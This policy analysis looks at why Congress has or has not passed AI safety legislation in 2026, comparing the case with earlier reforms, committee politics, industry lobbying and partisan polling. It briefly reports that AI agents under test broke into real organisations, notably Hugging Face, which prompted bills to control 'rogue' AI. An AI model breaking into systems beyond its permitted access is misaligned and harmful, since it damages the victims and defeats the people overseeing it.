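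Supporters of a data security law lacked a bill that the main interests could accept. Companies wanted a federal standard to replace state laws, while many Democrats and state officials wanted to keep the stricter state laws. Banks and retailers disagreed about who should pay after a breach, and several committees claimed jurisdiction. The harm was also hard to see, since a person whose identity was stolen two years later could rarely trace the crime to Equifax. Existing laws also provided some redress. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay up to $700 million to settle claims by federal agencies and states.

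### The AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test broke into real organisations, most notably Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some members of Congress responded within days of that break-in, which happened in July. On 23 July, Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) and *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) both link to the break-in.

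Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September and cited Hugging Face as a reason for it. The bill would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways of finding and controlling AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

Other proposals were already under way. Crowell & Moring dates Jay Obernolte's frontier safety proposal to June, although WLRN reports that he and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed a federal testing programme for advanced AI in September 2025. In the Senate, the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were revising a bill they had first introduced in November 2023, and a committee had approved the earlier version. By mid-September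 2026, their draft would have let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Other events besides the break-ins also put pressure on Congress. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites sources who said the main reason for the Senate talks was the resignation of a researcher at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. He had warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade. On 12 September the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Even if Congress had passed a law that month, it would have been hard to say which event caused it.

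On 15 September Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that no bill appeared to have enough support. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, was working towards a committee vote but did not know whether the parties would agree. The prominent hearings in early December were about Nvidia's chief executive and the risk of advanced chips reaching China. AP reports that the hearings added to the sense of urgency about AI, but they arose from a different scandal. By 4 December neither the talks nor the bills had produced a safety law.

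The table compares the time that Congress took after each event.

| Event | Already before Congress | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir deaths, autumn 1937 | A bill, since 1933 | Law, 25 June 1938 | About 8 months |
| Thalidomide story, 15 July 1962 | A bill, since 1961 | Law, 10 October 1962 | Under 3 months |
| Enron bankruptcy, 2 December 2001 | Ideas, but no comprehensive bill | Law, 30 July 2002 | About 8 months |
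| Equifax announcement, 7 September 2017 | Several competing proposals | No comparable law | – |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Several competing proposals | No law by 4 December 2026 | Under 5 months so far |

It is therefore too early to call the response to Hugging Face a failure. Two of the three laws took longer than Congress has had since July. The House planned to be away from mid-September until after the midterm elections, whereas in 1962 and 2002 Congress finished its work before the midterms, when members could still campaign on it.

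The size of the harm only partly explains whether Congress acts. Thalidomide did most of its damage abroad, but Congress still passed a law in response. The Equifax breach affected nearly half the country and led to no comparable law. The thalidomide case should encourage supporters of AI regulation, since there are no reports of deaths from the AI break-ins. But Americans in 1962 could see photographs of the injured children. The best-known victim of the AI incidents is a technology company, and few voters would notice a break-in at its servers.

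A technical subject doesn't necessarily stop a law from passing either. Most people couldn't follow Enron's accounts, but anyone could understand losing a pension. The harder problem is that politicians disagree about what the AI incidents mean, as they did about Three Mile Island. Gottheimer and Lawler treat the Hugging Face break-in as a warning about systems that act without human oversight. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, said in September that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could regulate themselves.

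AI safety may be acquiring the kind of organised community that Birkland found behind earthquake policy. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus plans to investigate the causes of AI failures quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. If another incident occurs, members will be able to ask the caucus for an explanation, which could reduce arguments about what happened.

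The Democratic takeover in January could open a policy window without another disaster. Sponsors would still have to agree on one bill, which supporters of a data security law never did after Equifax. They would also need a president willing to sign it, as Roosevelt, Kennedy and Bush were, but Trump has called the alarm about AI a "hoax".

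## How does AI regulation differ from earlier landmark reforms?

A frontier AI safety law has fewer visible victims to motivate it than the civil rights, clean air and drug laws had, and more congressional committees can claim jurisdiction over it. Both differences make it harder to pass. But it would regulate only a handful of companies, and several of them say they want rules, while few carmakers or drug manufacturers said so about theirs.

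### Who gains and who pays

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that the politics of a proposal depend on who would gain from it and who would pay. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he first explored the idea in *Political Organizations* and developed it in a 1980 book that drew on his students' research into government agencies. A cost or benefit that falls on a few companies gives each of them a strong reason to lobby. The same amount spread over millions of people gives none of them much reason to do anything. This produces four types of politics:

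| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **A few pay** | Interest group politics (workplace safety rules, with unions against employers) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing tax loopholes) |
| **Many pay** | Client politics (price supports for sugar growers) | Majoritarian politics (the creation of Social Security in 1935) |

The examples come from *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter that builds on Wilson's work.

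Frontier AI safety looks most like entrepreneurial politics, because everyone would gain a little from a lower risk of catastrophe, while a few developers would pay for the safety plans and audits. The chapter argues that such proposals usually fail because only their opponents are organised. Even after a shocking event, opponents can ask for more study until the public loses interest.

The "entrepreneur" is a politician or campaigner who takes up the cause of people who haven't organised. *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (Melnick, 1998) gives the example of Ralph Nader, who never tried to organise America's consumers. Nader labelled votes in Congress as for or against consumers, and election challengers used the labels against sitting members. Environmental groups copied him by publishing a list of the legislators with the worst records. The method works best on subjects that voters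 can follow. One environmental lobbyist told a conference that his side won when the media paid attention and lost when the issues were highly technical. This suggests that the method might not work well for a bill on a technical subject like auditing AI models.

AI safety may not fit this type. Its supporters have begun to organise. AP reports that in the first week of December a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign to halt frontier AI development, with a budget of at least $1 million. Some companies could also gain from a law, including the auditors who would inspect models.

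The costs could also spread well beyond the developers. If a law delayed better models, the businesses that use them and anyone whose pension holds technology shares would also bear costs. AI safety would then look more like majoritarian politics, where neither side fights very hard. The textbook chapter's example is a plan to find and divert dangerous asteroids. The chapter puts the chance of dying in an asteroid strike at about the same as in a plane crash, yet hardly anyone lobbies for or against the plan.

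*Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) notes that Wilson classifies policy changes by how they shift costs and benefits. This matters for AI because developers must already follow safety laws in several states. A federal law that added duties would raise their costs, but one that replaced the state laws with a weaker standard would lower them. Such a replacement could be client politics, even if its title mentioned safety.

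*Assessing the Lay of the Land* makes the more basic objection that the distribution of costs can't fully explain the politics, because lawmakers decide who will pay while writing a bill, as they did when they gave power plants free pollution allowances in 1990. The chapter's test is instead whether each side is organised. By that test, AI safety is already interest group politics, though the two sides are far from equal. Common Dreams' *Hakeem Jeffries Pilloried for Putting Pro-Industry Democrats on AI Policy Task Force* (2025), citing the *New York Times*, says that major AI companies and their backers had set aside more than $200 million to defeat critics of AI in the 2026 midterms.

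### AI and four earlier subjects

The table compares frontier AI with the subjects of four earlier reforms. The last column is a judgement about whether AI's position makes bipartisan passage easier or harder than it was for most of those reforms.

| Feature | Civil rights, 1964 | Air pollution, 1970 and 1990 | Drug safety, 1938 and 1962 | Atomic energy, 1946 | Frontier AI, 2026 | For AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
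| Identifiable victims | Millions, some of them on television | City residents, though few could trace an illness to one polluter | Poisoned patients and injured children | People in Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Hacked companies | Harder |
| Certainty of harm | Beyond doubt | Smog was obvious, other effects less so | Clear after each scandal | Clear after two bombings | Break-ins proven, catastrophe disputed | Harder |
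| Regulated firms | Very many, divided by region | Carmakers and utilities, mostly opposed | Many manufacturers, mostly opposed | Government contractors | A handful, divided | Easier |
| Technical change | Hardly relevant | Gradual | Gradual | Fast, but under government control | Very fast | Harder |
| Foreign rivalry | Segregation embarrassed the country abroad | Minor | Minor | Fear of losing the bomb's secrets | Competition with China | Harder |
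| Moral framing | Equal rights | Health and nature | Protecting patients | Survival and civilian control | Human control of machines | Easier |
| Government expertise | Strong | Weak in 1970, strong by 1990 | Strong | Very strong | Weaker than the companies' | Harder |
| Main committees | One in each chamber | One in each chamber | One in each chamber | A special committee in the Senate | Many | Harder |

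Several of these judgements are debatable. Rivalry with China helps supporters of chip export limits, and could help a bill requiring developers to protect their models from theft. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a House Democrat from Silicon Valley, says competition with China is the argument he hears against safety rules. Liccardo plans a bill that would let American labs and universities work with Chinese counterparts on testing methods. If China agreed to take part, that would address the fear that only American companies will be careful.

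Moral framing probably helps an AI safety law, because neither party is identified with the idea that people should stay in control of machines. AP reports that Americans overwhelmingly want the government to make keeping people in control a priority. Supporters of civil rights in 1964 also had a principle that most Americans claimed to believe in, but they could point to particular laws and signs that violated it. Nobody can yet point to the moment when people lose control of AI, so members of Congress can agree with the goal and still reject every bill.

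AI changes quickly, which makes it hard to write rules that last. The Clean Air Act of 1970 could set a target for cars several years ahead because Congress could predict what a car would be by then. A law that applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations may soon cover the wrong models if developers find ways to get the same abilities from less computation. Congress could let an agency update the number, but that would give members who distrust the agency a reason to vote no.

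Expertise was less of a problem in drug regulation, because the Food and Drug Administration employed scientists who could judge a manufacturer's evidence. In AI, most of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that make them. The FRONTIER Act is meant to address this by requiring developers to submit to review by independent verification organisations. Those organisations would need staff who could earn much more at a developer, and someone would have to check that the organisations stayed independent of the companies they reviewed.

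### Atomic energy in 1946

The closest precedent is probably the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Congress was legislating on a new technology that few members understood and that had recently helped to end a war.

Andrew May, the Kentucky Democrat who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, and Edwin Johnson, a Democratic senator from Colorado, introduced the first atomic energy bill in October 1945. The Army had helped draft it. May sent it to his own committee, which held hearings on 9 October. People who broke the bill's secrecy rules could have faced ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

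Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb thought the May–Johnson bill gave the military too much power over their field. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how they became political activists to oppose it. Nobody could dismiss them as ignorant of the technology. Some AI researchers are in a similar position today when they warn about the models they have worked on.

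Senators also disagreed about which committee should handle atomic energy. Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, proposed a joint House-Senate committee but failed to get it. Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat in his first term, then persuaded the Senate to create a special committee and became its chair, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. President Harry Truman withdrew his support for the May–Johnson bill. McMahon's committee held daily hearings until 20 December, when he introduced his own bill for civilian control.

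General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, objected that McMahon's bill was weak on security and put atomic weapons in civilian hands. But Truman (1946) wrote to McMahon on 2 February urging Congress to pass a law "with utmost speed". The committee's final version set up a military liaison committee alongside the civilian commission, which gave the armed forces a say but not control.

The Senate passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 by voice vote on 1 June, after little more than two hours of debate, as Time reported. The House sent the bill to May's committee, and May reported it back on 10 July (May, 1946, *Atomic power. Atomic energy act of 1946*). Ten days later the House passed it 265–79. Democrats held about 240 House seats, so at least 20 Republicans must have voted for it. The two chambers agreed on a compromise on 26 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August. The whole process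 took nearly a year, according to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

In the opening section of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress wrote that the effects of civilian atomic energy on society "cannot now be determined" and that any law would need revision. People who say it is too early to regulate AI are therefore asking Congress to wait for more certainty than it had in 1946.

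AI regulation differs from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 in who owns the technology. In 1946 the government already owned the bombs, the materials and the factories, so Congress was mainly deciding which officials would run a government monopoly. There was no private nuclear power industry to lobby against the law. Frontier AI models belong to private companies with customers and investors, and a safety law would regulate how those companies run their business.

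Doing nothing was also less attractive in 1946, because without a new law the Army would have stayed in charge of atomic energy, which the scientists, Truman and many members of Congress didn't want. In 2026 a company that dislikes regulation only has to wait. In Krehbiel's terms, the status quo of 1946 was probably outside the gridlock interval, but it is not clear that the absence of AI rules is.

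Rivalry with other countries also affected support for regulation differently. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, in *Atomic Energy Acts*, say the law reflected a desire to keep the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, so members who feared the Soviet Union had a reason to vote for strict control. The monopoly ended with the Soviet test of 1949, and the secrecy rules damaged relations with Britain, which had helped to develop the bomb. The United States has no monopoly on advanced AI to protect, and strict control at home can seem to help a competitor.

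After Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission, which the act had created, had to both promote the industry and regulate it. Critics thought it was too close to the companies, and in 1974 Congress gave the regulatory work to a separate agency. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, want to put a permanent AI safety board inside the Department of Commerce, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). That department also promotes American business, so the board could face the same conflict.

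### Companies that ask for regulation

Private ownership would be a bigger obstacle if every AI company opposed a law, but many industry leaders said in autumn 2026 that governments could play a crucial role in supervising AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI's future had a one in four chance of going "really, really badly". Executives rarely say such things about their own products, and these warnings help members of Congress who want to vote for a law without seeming hostile to business.

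The warnings could also serve the companies' interests. Melnick explains how through the work of Robert Leone, who studied the winners and losers from regulation. A new rule raises costs by different amounts for different firms, but they all sell at much the same market price. For each unit sold:

change in profit = rise in price − rise in cost

A safety rule could benefit large AI developers because safety staff and audits cost much the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose a rule raises the market price of an AI service by $3 per unit. A large developer whose costs rise by $1 per unit would gain $2 on each unit, while a smaller competitor whose costs rise by $5 would lose $2.

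But many AI bills exempt small developers, which makes them a poor way to keep out new competitors. Melnick also doubts that companies often plan such gains in advance, since they seldom know what a rule will cost them or their competitors until it takes effect. And managers dislike losing control of their business, even when a rule might be profitable.

Melnick lists other reasons for a company to support regulation. If it expects some law to pass, it may back the version it dislikes least. A company that operates in many states may prefer one national standard to fifty different ones. A company could have either motive whether or not it believes its own warnings.

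A company's sincerity about regulation is easier to judge when a specific bill would burden it. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he favored creating an agency to license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. He may have changed his mind about the risks of regulation, but licensing was also a much more distant prospect in 2023. Anthropic endorsed California's frontier AI bill in September 2025, while industry groups opposed it. That is better evidence of sincerity, although Anthropic was already publishing much of what the bill required.

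Other companies have been trying to prevent regulation. MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts* reports that Microsoft supported a moratorium on state AI laws. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia all signed the accord with Trump in September, but signing a voluntary agreement commits them to little. AP notes that it is unclear how much oversight the companies would accept in practice.

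For a bill's sponsors, the companies' motives matter less than which duties they would accept. Liccardo told Saxena that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. He didn't list government power to suspend a model among those measures. A bill limited to the measures both groups support would be easier to pass, but it may not change developers' behavior much if they are willing to accept its duties.

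Divided industries are also easier to regulate. Melnick writes that business "may be organized, but it is seldom united", and that trade associations often can't agree on a position when a rule would help some members and hurt others. But companies that support a rule rarely get it passed alone. The economist Bruce Yandle called their typical alliance with moral campaigners "Baptists and bootleggers", after the two groups that benefited when states banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, and bootleggers gained a day without legal competitors. Melnick considers the bootleggers the junior partners, because they can't keep a law in place once the moral campaign fades. Makers of ethanol and methanol struggled in Congress even with environmentalists on their side, because their self-interest was obvious.

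Congress doesn't have to let companies keep what they gain from regulation. American manufacturers of ozone-damaging chemicals supported an international treaty to limit those chemicals once they saw that the treaty could be very profitable for them. Congress later taxed those profits away.

### Which committee?

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered research funding, cybersecurity, teaching, job training and safety rules for the largest models. Saxena reports that it would have gone to as many as eight House committees if they had introduced it as one bill.

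A simple calculation shows why they didn't. If each committee had an 80% chance of approving its part, and each decided independently, the chance that all eight would approve is:

0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

If committees decided independently, a bill that needs several of them would have a 17% chance of clearing them all, compared with 80% for a bill that needs only one. In practice, committees watch each other and the party leadership, and a Speaker who wants a bill can set deadlines for them. But even one slow committee can use up much of a two-year Congress.

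The sponsors therefore split up the draft. Eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July. The sponsors put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July and which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. By mid-September none of these bills had reached the House floor, and the FRONTIER Act had not had a hearing. Splitting the draft let the less controversial parts advance, but it separated the safety rules from provisions other members wanted, such as money for research and training. Obernolte hoped to recombine the bills for a vote in December.

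Some Democrats instead want a new select committee on AI, which is a committee that a chamber creates for a particular subject. Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked Senate leaders for one on 9 September, and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico did the same on 24 September. Luján wrote that his would "complement, not displace" the existing committees (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). He argued that caucuses and working groups had taught members about AI but couldn't build up expertise or supervise the subject over many years.

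John Hickenlooper of Colorado also proposed a Senate select committee, and withheld his support in the party's leadership election while asking Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen for their plans. Van Hollen's joint committee, like Luján's panel, would have left legislation to the existing committees. Some powerful senators were less keen, according to an AP report carried by WFTV. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first, and Bernie Sanders, who is likely to chair the health and labour committee, did not endorse the idea. Ted Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", but he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk.

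Schumer's office says he is preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee chairs, who would have the most to lose from a new committee. His 38–12 victory, reported in WPXI's *The Latest*, was not a vote on creating that committee.

McMahon's committee helped pass the 1946 law because it wrote the bill. A committee that could only hold hearings and make recommendations would still have to persuade Commerce and the other committees to act. It might produce a better bill and would give members from both parties a place to work together, but any existing chair could block the result. A committee with the power to send its own bills to the floor would solve that problem but meet much more resistance from the chairs.

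Van Hollen also endorsed a Senate rule change that could help without a new committee. Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, have proposed faster floor votes for bipartisan bills that a committee has approved. Bills would need two-thirds of the Senate to pass this way, so the procedure would suit those that have wide support but never get floor time.

### What visible victims can achieve

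Two recent technology bills addressed harms with easily recognisable victims, but only one became law. The one that did, the Take It Down Act of 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. It also requires websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. One of its best-known supporters was Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had used AI to make a fake nude picture of her.

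Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar sponsored the bill in the Senate, which passed it without opposition in February 2025. The House passed it 409–2 in April, and Trump, whose wife Melania had campaigned for it, signed it in May. Some civil liberties groups warned that people could use the removal rule against lawful material, but the large platforms mostly supported the bill. They already removed many such images, and the criminal penalties applied to the people who posted them.

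Parents, many of whom had lost children, also went to Washington to ask for the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). An art installation in Los Angeles in February 2026 showed pictures of 50 children who had died because of online harm. Richard Blumenthal and the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn first introduced the bill in 2022. It would give platforms a "duty of care", requiring them to take reasonable steps in designing their products to prevent harms such as eating disorders and depression. The Senate passed it 91–3 in July 2024 as part of a larger package, but House leaders never held a vote.

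The House passed its own bill, the KIDS Act, by 267–117 on 29 June 2026. It has no duty of care and calls only for platforms to have "reasonable policies" against certain harms, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Blackburn, Blumenthal and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed it as too weak. Free-speech groups objected to both approaches because platforms that feared lawsuits might take down lawful posts. Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open* reports that the Senate committee approved KOSA in August, but Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass it by unanimous consent on 30 September. KOSA was still before Congress in November.

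Recognisable victims therefore helped to get both subjects onto the agenda, but their cases couldn't settle what platforms should have to do. It is much harder to judge whether a company took reasonable care in designing a product than whether a website removed an image within 48 hours. A frontier AI safety law would raise the same difficulty by requiring developers to manage catastrophic risks. Free-speech objections to such a law might be weaker, since rules on preventing cyberattacks have less to do with what users can say.

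Liccardo complains that Congress is repeating its mistake with social media by waiting for documented harm from AI before it acts. But KOSA's history suggests that documented harm may not be enough to get a law passed. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to about $17 billion to settle the states' claims over harm to young people, subject to court approval. In November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general asked Congress to pass KOSA so that similar protections would cover the rest of the industry. At that point, the House and Senate still had different bills.

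## Are Republicans and Democrats dividing over AI?

Republicans and Democrats in Congress are dividing over AI. By June 2026, most Republicans with a known view of AI were favourable to it, and most Democrats were critical. Voters are less divided, and each party is also divided internally. Bills that only require companies to disclose information can still win support from both parties, but agreement tends to break down when a bill gives the government more power over companies.

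### How an issue becomes partisan

When an issue is new, few voters have a settled opinion and few politicians have a record to defend. That changes once leaders of the two parties take opposite positions. Interest groups and donors then support the friendlier party, which gives its members another reason not to change their minds. Voters who know little about the subject can adopt the opinion of politicians they already trust. Once enough voters do, a member who breaks with the party risks losing a primary.

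Party leaders were still cooperating on AI in 2024, when the House appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told the Washington news outlet NOTUS that Trump's hands-off approach then "really set things back in Congress". Republican voters still hear conflicting advice. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes Joe Allen, an AI critic who works on Steve Bannon's podcast. Allen thinks people look to politicians for signals. Trump tells them to trust technology executives, while Republicans such as Marsha Blackburn and Marjorie Taylor Greene warn them not to.

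### The first state laws on AI

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, uses a survey and case studies of four laws to examine how AI began to divide state legislators between 2019 and 2022. Legislators could split along party lines over how to define the problem, which policy tool to use, which groups to listen to, or which existing field of policy a bill belonged to. Because AI touches so many fields, sponsors had some choice about where to place a bill, and the paper calls choosing among them "subsystem shopping".

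A December 2021 survey went by email to 7,355 state legislators. Only 129 offices, about 2%, answered, though they came from 44 states. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

When the survey offered two opposing statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose the one that described AI's social and ethical risks as a major concern. About two-thirds of all respondents wanted regulation to start immediately. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most other Republicans wanted looser oversight, and 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support expanding the government's AI expertise.

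The question closest to frontier safety was about making companies assess the risks of certain AI products. Only 45% of legislators supported this, with no statistically significant difference between the parties. That finding is weaker than it sounds, because the sample had only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. If opinion is evenly split, the smallest party gap that such a sample can distinguish from chance is roughly:

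1.96 × √(0.25/43 + 0.25/84) ≈ 0.18

The survey would therefore usually fail to detect a real gap of 12 points. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is large enough to take more seriously, although the low response rate could still have distorted it.

One of the four laws, passed by Idaho in 2019, covered software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The original bill required proof that the software was free of bias, but opponents denied that there was any racial bias. The Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and kept a rule opening the software to public inspection, and the bill passed unanimously. The bail industry helped draft the bill because the software threatened its business.

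A 2019 Illinois law, passed with support from both parties, required employers to tell job applicants if AI would assess their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, an amendment required companies to report applicants' race if they relied on AI alone to decide whom to interview in person. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, but a small group of Republicans voted against it.

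In 2021, Colorado Democrats passed a law on insurers' use of AI in a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the bill or asked for drastic changes, and 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. The next year, a stricter bill paused purchases of facial recognition systems by police and schools. It won some Republican votes, including some from legislators who had spoken against the insurance bill. Six academics testified for it, and only two industry witnesses opposed it.

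Jacobson and colleagues suggest that Colorado's facial recognition bill did better because the businesses and agencies that used the technology were divided or absent, which left its developers to fight alone. Frontier AI developers might also have to fight a safety law alone if it cost their customers little. But the Colorado bill restricted public bodies, and Republicans may be less willing to put similar limits on private companies.

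The study covers only laws that passed, so it can't show how often party conflict killed a bill. None of the four laws dealt with catastrophic risk. The study also ends around the time ChatGPT made AI a national subject, and developers have since become better at lobbying.

### Where members of Congress stand

In the first half of 2026, NOTUS tried to record where every member of Congress stood on AI. It collected their public statements and the bills they had sponsored, then labelled each member generally positive, generally critical, or mixed. It emailed every member to ask whether their label was right. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements, and NOTUS changed some labels as a result.

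NOTUS found enough material to classify 256 members, just under half of Congress. Nearly 70% of the 118 Republicans were positive and fewer than 15% critical. Nearly 60% of the 134 Democrats were critical and fewer than 15% positive.

Democrats seem less comfortable with their position than Republicans do. NOTUS first labelled a dozen more Democrats critical, but moved them to the mixed group after their staff objected that their views were more nuanced. Without those changes, close to 70% of Democrats would have been labelled critical, about the same as the share of Republicans labelled positive. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that its member was very positive.

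NOTUS acknowledges that its method was subjective, and its labels combine very different subjects. A senator could earn a positive label by calling for faster permits for data centres, or a critical one by worrying about privacy. Neither position shows how the senator would vote on safety audits. The count was also done before the Hugging Face break-in in July, and it covers the Congress that is about to leave office after the November midterms.

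### What voters say

Most Republicans and Democrats think AI is developing too fast in the United States, though Democrats are considerably more likely to say so. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports these results from a poll of 2,140 adults that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research carried out on 24–28 September. Overall, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 8% said too slow and about a quarter said the pace was right.

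Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In the same poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), an AP story in the Los Angeles Times, adds that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Republicans and Democrats largely agreed on protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, which about eight in ten adults considered extremely or very important. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats cared more about the environment.

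*Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why*, written by the consultancy Penta before the midterms, collects several other polls. One is about requiring a safety review before companies release new models, which is close to what a frontier AI safety law might do. Penta took that poll's figure from NBC News, which credited the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation. Penta gives the gap between the parties but not each party's level of support or the question's wording. The table shows the party gaps in these polls beside the AP-NORC result.

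| Question | Pollster | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI developing too fast? | AP-NORC | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Should there be a national moratorium on data centres? | Heatmap News | 66% | 55% | 11 |
| Should new models need a safety review before release? | AI Policy Institute | – | – | 12 |
| Do you trust the government to regulate AI? | Pew Research Center | – | – | 13 |
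| Do you worry about losing your own job? | Reuters/Ipsos | – | – | 14 |

The questions here are paraphrased. Penta argues that the parties agree on physical matters, such as where to put data centres, and divide over abstract ones, such as jobs and trust in government. Its figures barely support that, because the gaps between the parties range only from 11 to 14 points. Differences of two or three points mean little when the pollsters and wording vary.

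### Data centres, jobs and catastrophe

After the midterms, many people quoted an NBC News exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% said crucial and 33% said major. It describes the question as being about data centres alone, whereas Crowell & Moring describe it as being about AI and data centres. Either way, the poll did not measure fear of a catastrophe, because the 56% would include voters worried about electricity bills as well as those afraid of losing control of AI.

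Opposition to data centres was strong. In the same exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose one in their community. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took hard-line positions against data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held. Mills' *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reports that opponents of development also won 40 of 41 local ballot contests.

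But Mills also quotes Brent Buchanan, whose Republican polling firm, Cygnal, asked voters after the election what had driven their vote. AI came last, at 1%. Both results can be right, because many people call an issue a major factor when a pollster asks about it separately, even if they would never put it first. Respondents to Buchanan's poll still named AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

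A CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September comes closer to measuring fear of catastrophe. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worry that people will use them to harm others. Views did not closely follow party. Very few respondents wanted to stop AI altogether, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China does. People who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other risks, so these fears are hard to separate completely.

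Data centres could make AI more partisan even though many Republican voters dislike them. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a Hart Research poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas. The result calls for some caution because an advocacy group, Climate Power, released it. If Democratic strategists believe it, they have a reason to keep attacking Republicans over data centres, which could make cooperation on AI safety harder.

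Republicans could also change sides. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he said it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. He still lost to his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, who had called it a pause "in name only".

### Divisions inside the parties

Republican critics of AI include nationalists such as Steve Bannon, religious conservatives, and parents worried about chatbots. The industry's allies include Ted Cruz and investors such as Marc Andreessen. The two sides fought in 2025 over a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by a vote of 99–1. Woolf reports that 17 Republican governors signed a letter opposing the ban.

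Some of the Republican opposition to AI comes from religious belief as well as views on regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs a group calling for caution on AI, told Woolf that many evangelicals believe God gave humans a special place that machines should not take. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, quotes the conservative researcher Michael Toscano, who wants Trump to listen to religious Americans, workers and child-safety campaigners instead of his technology advisers.

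Republicans who oppose a ban on state AI rules don't necessarily want federal ones. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator who campaigned against the ban, wanted Texas to keep its "light touch". Greene objected that the ban violated states' rights, an objection that could also apply to a federal safety law. Several of the loudest populists, including Bannon, have no vote in Congress. By NOTUS's count, at most 17 of the Republicans whose views it could classify were critical of AI. But four Republican senators would be enough for cloture if the Democrats vote together.

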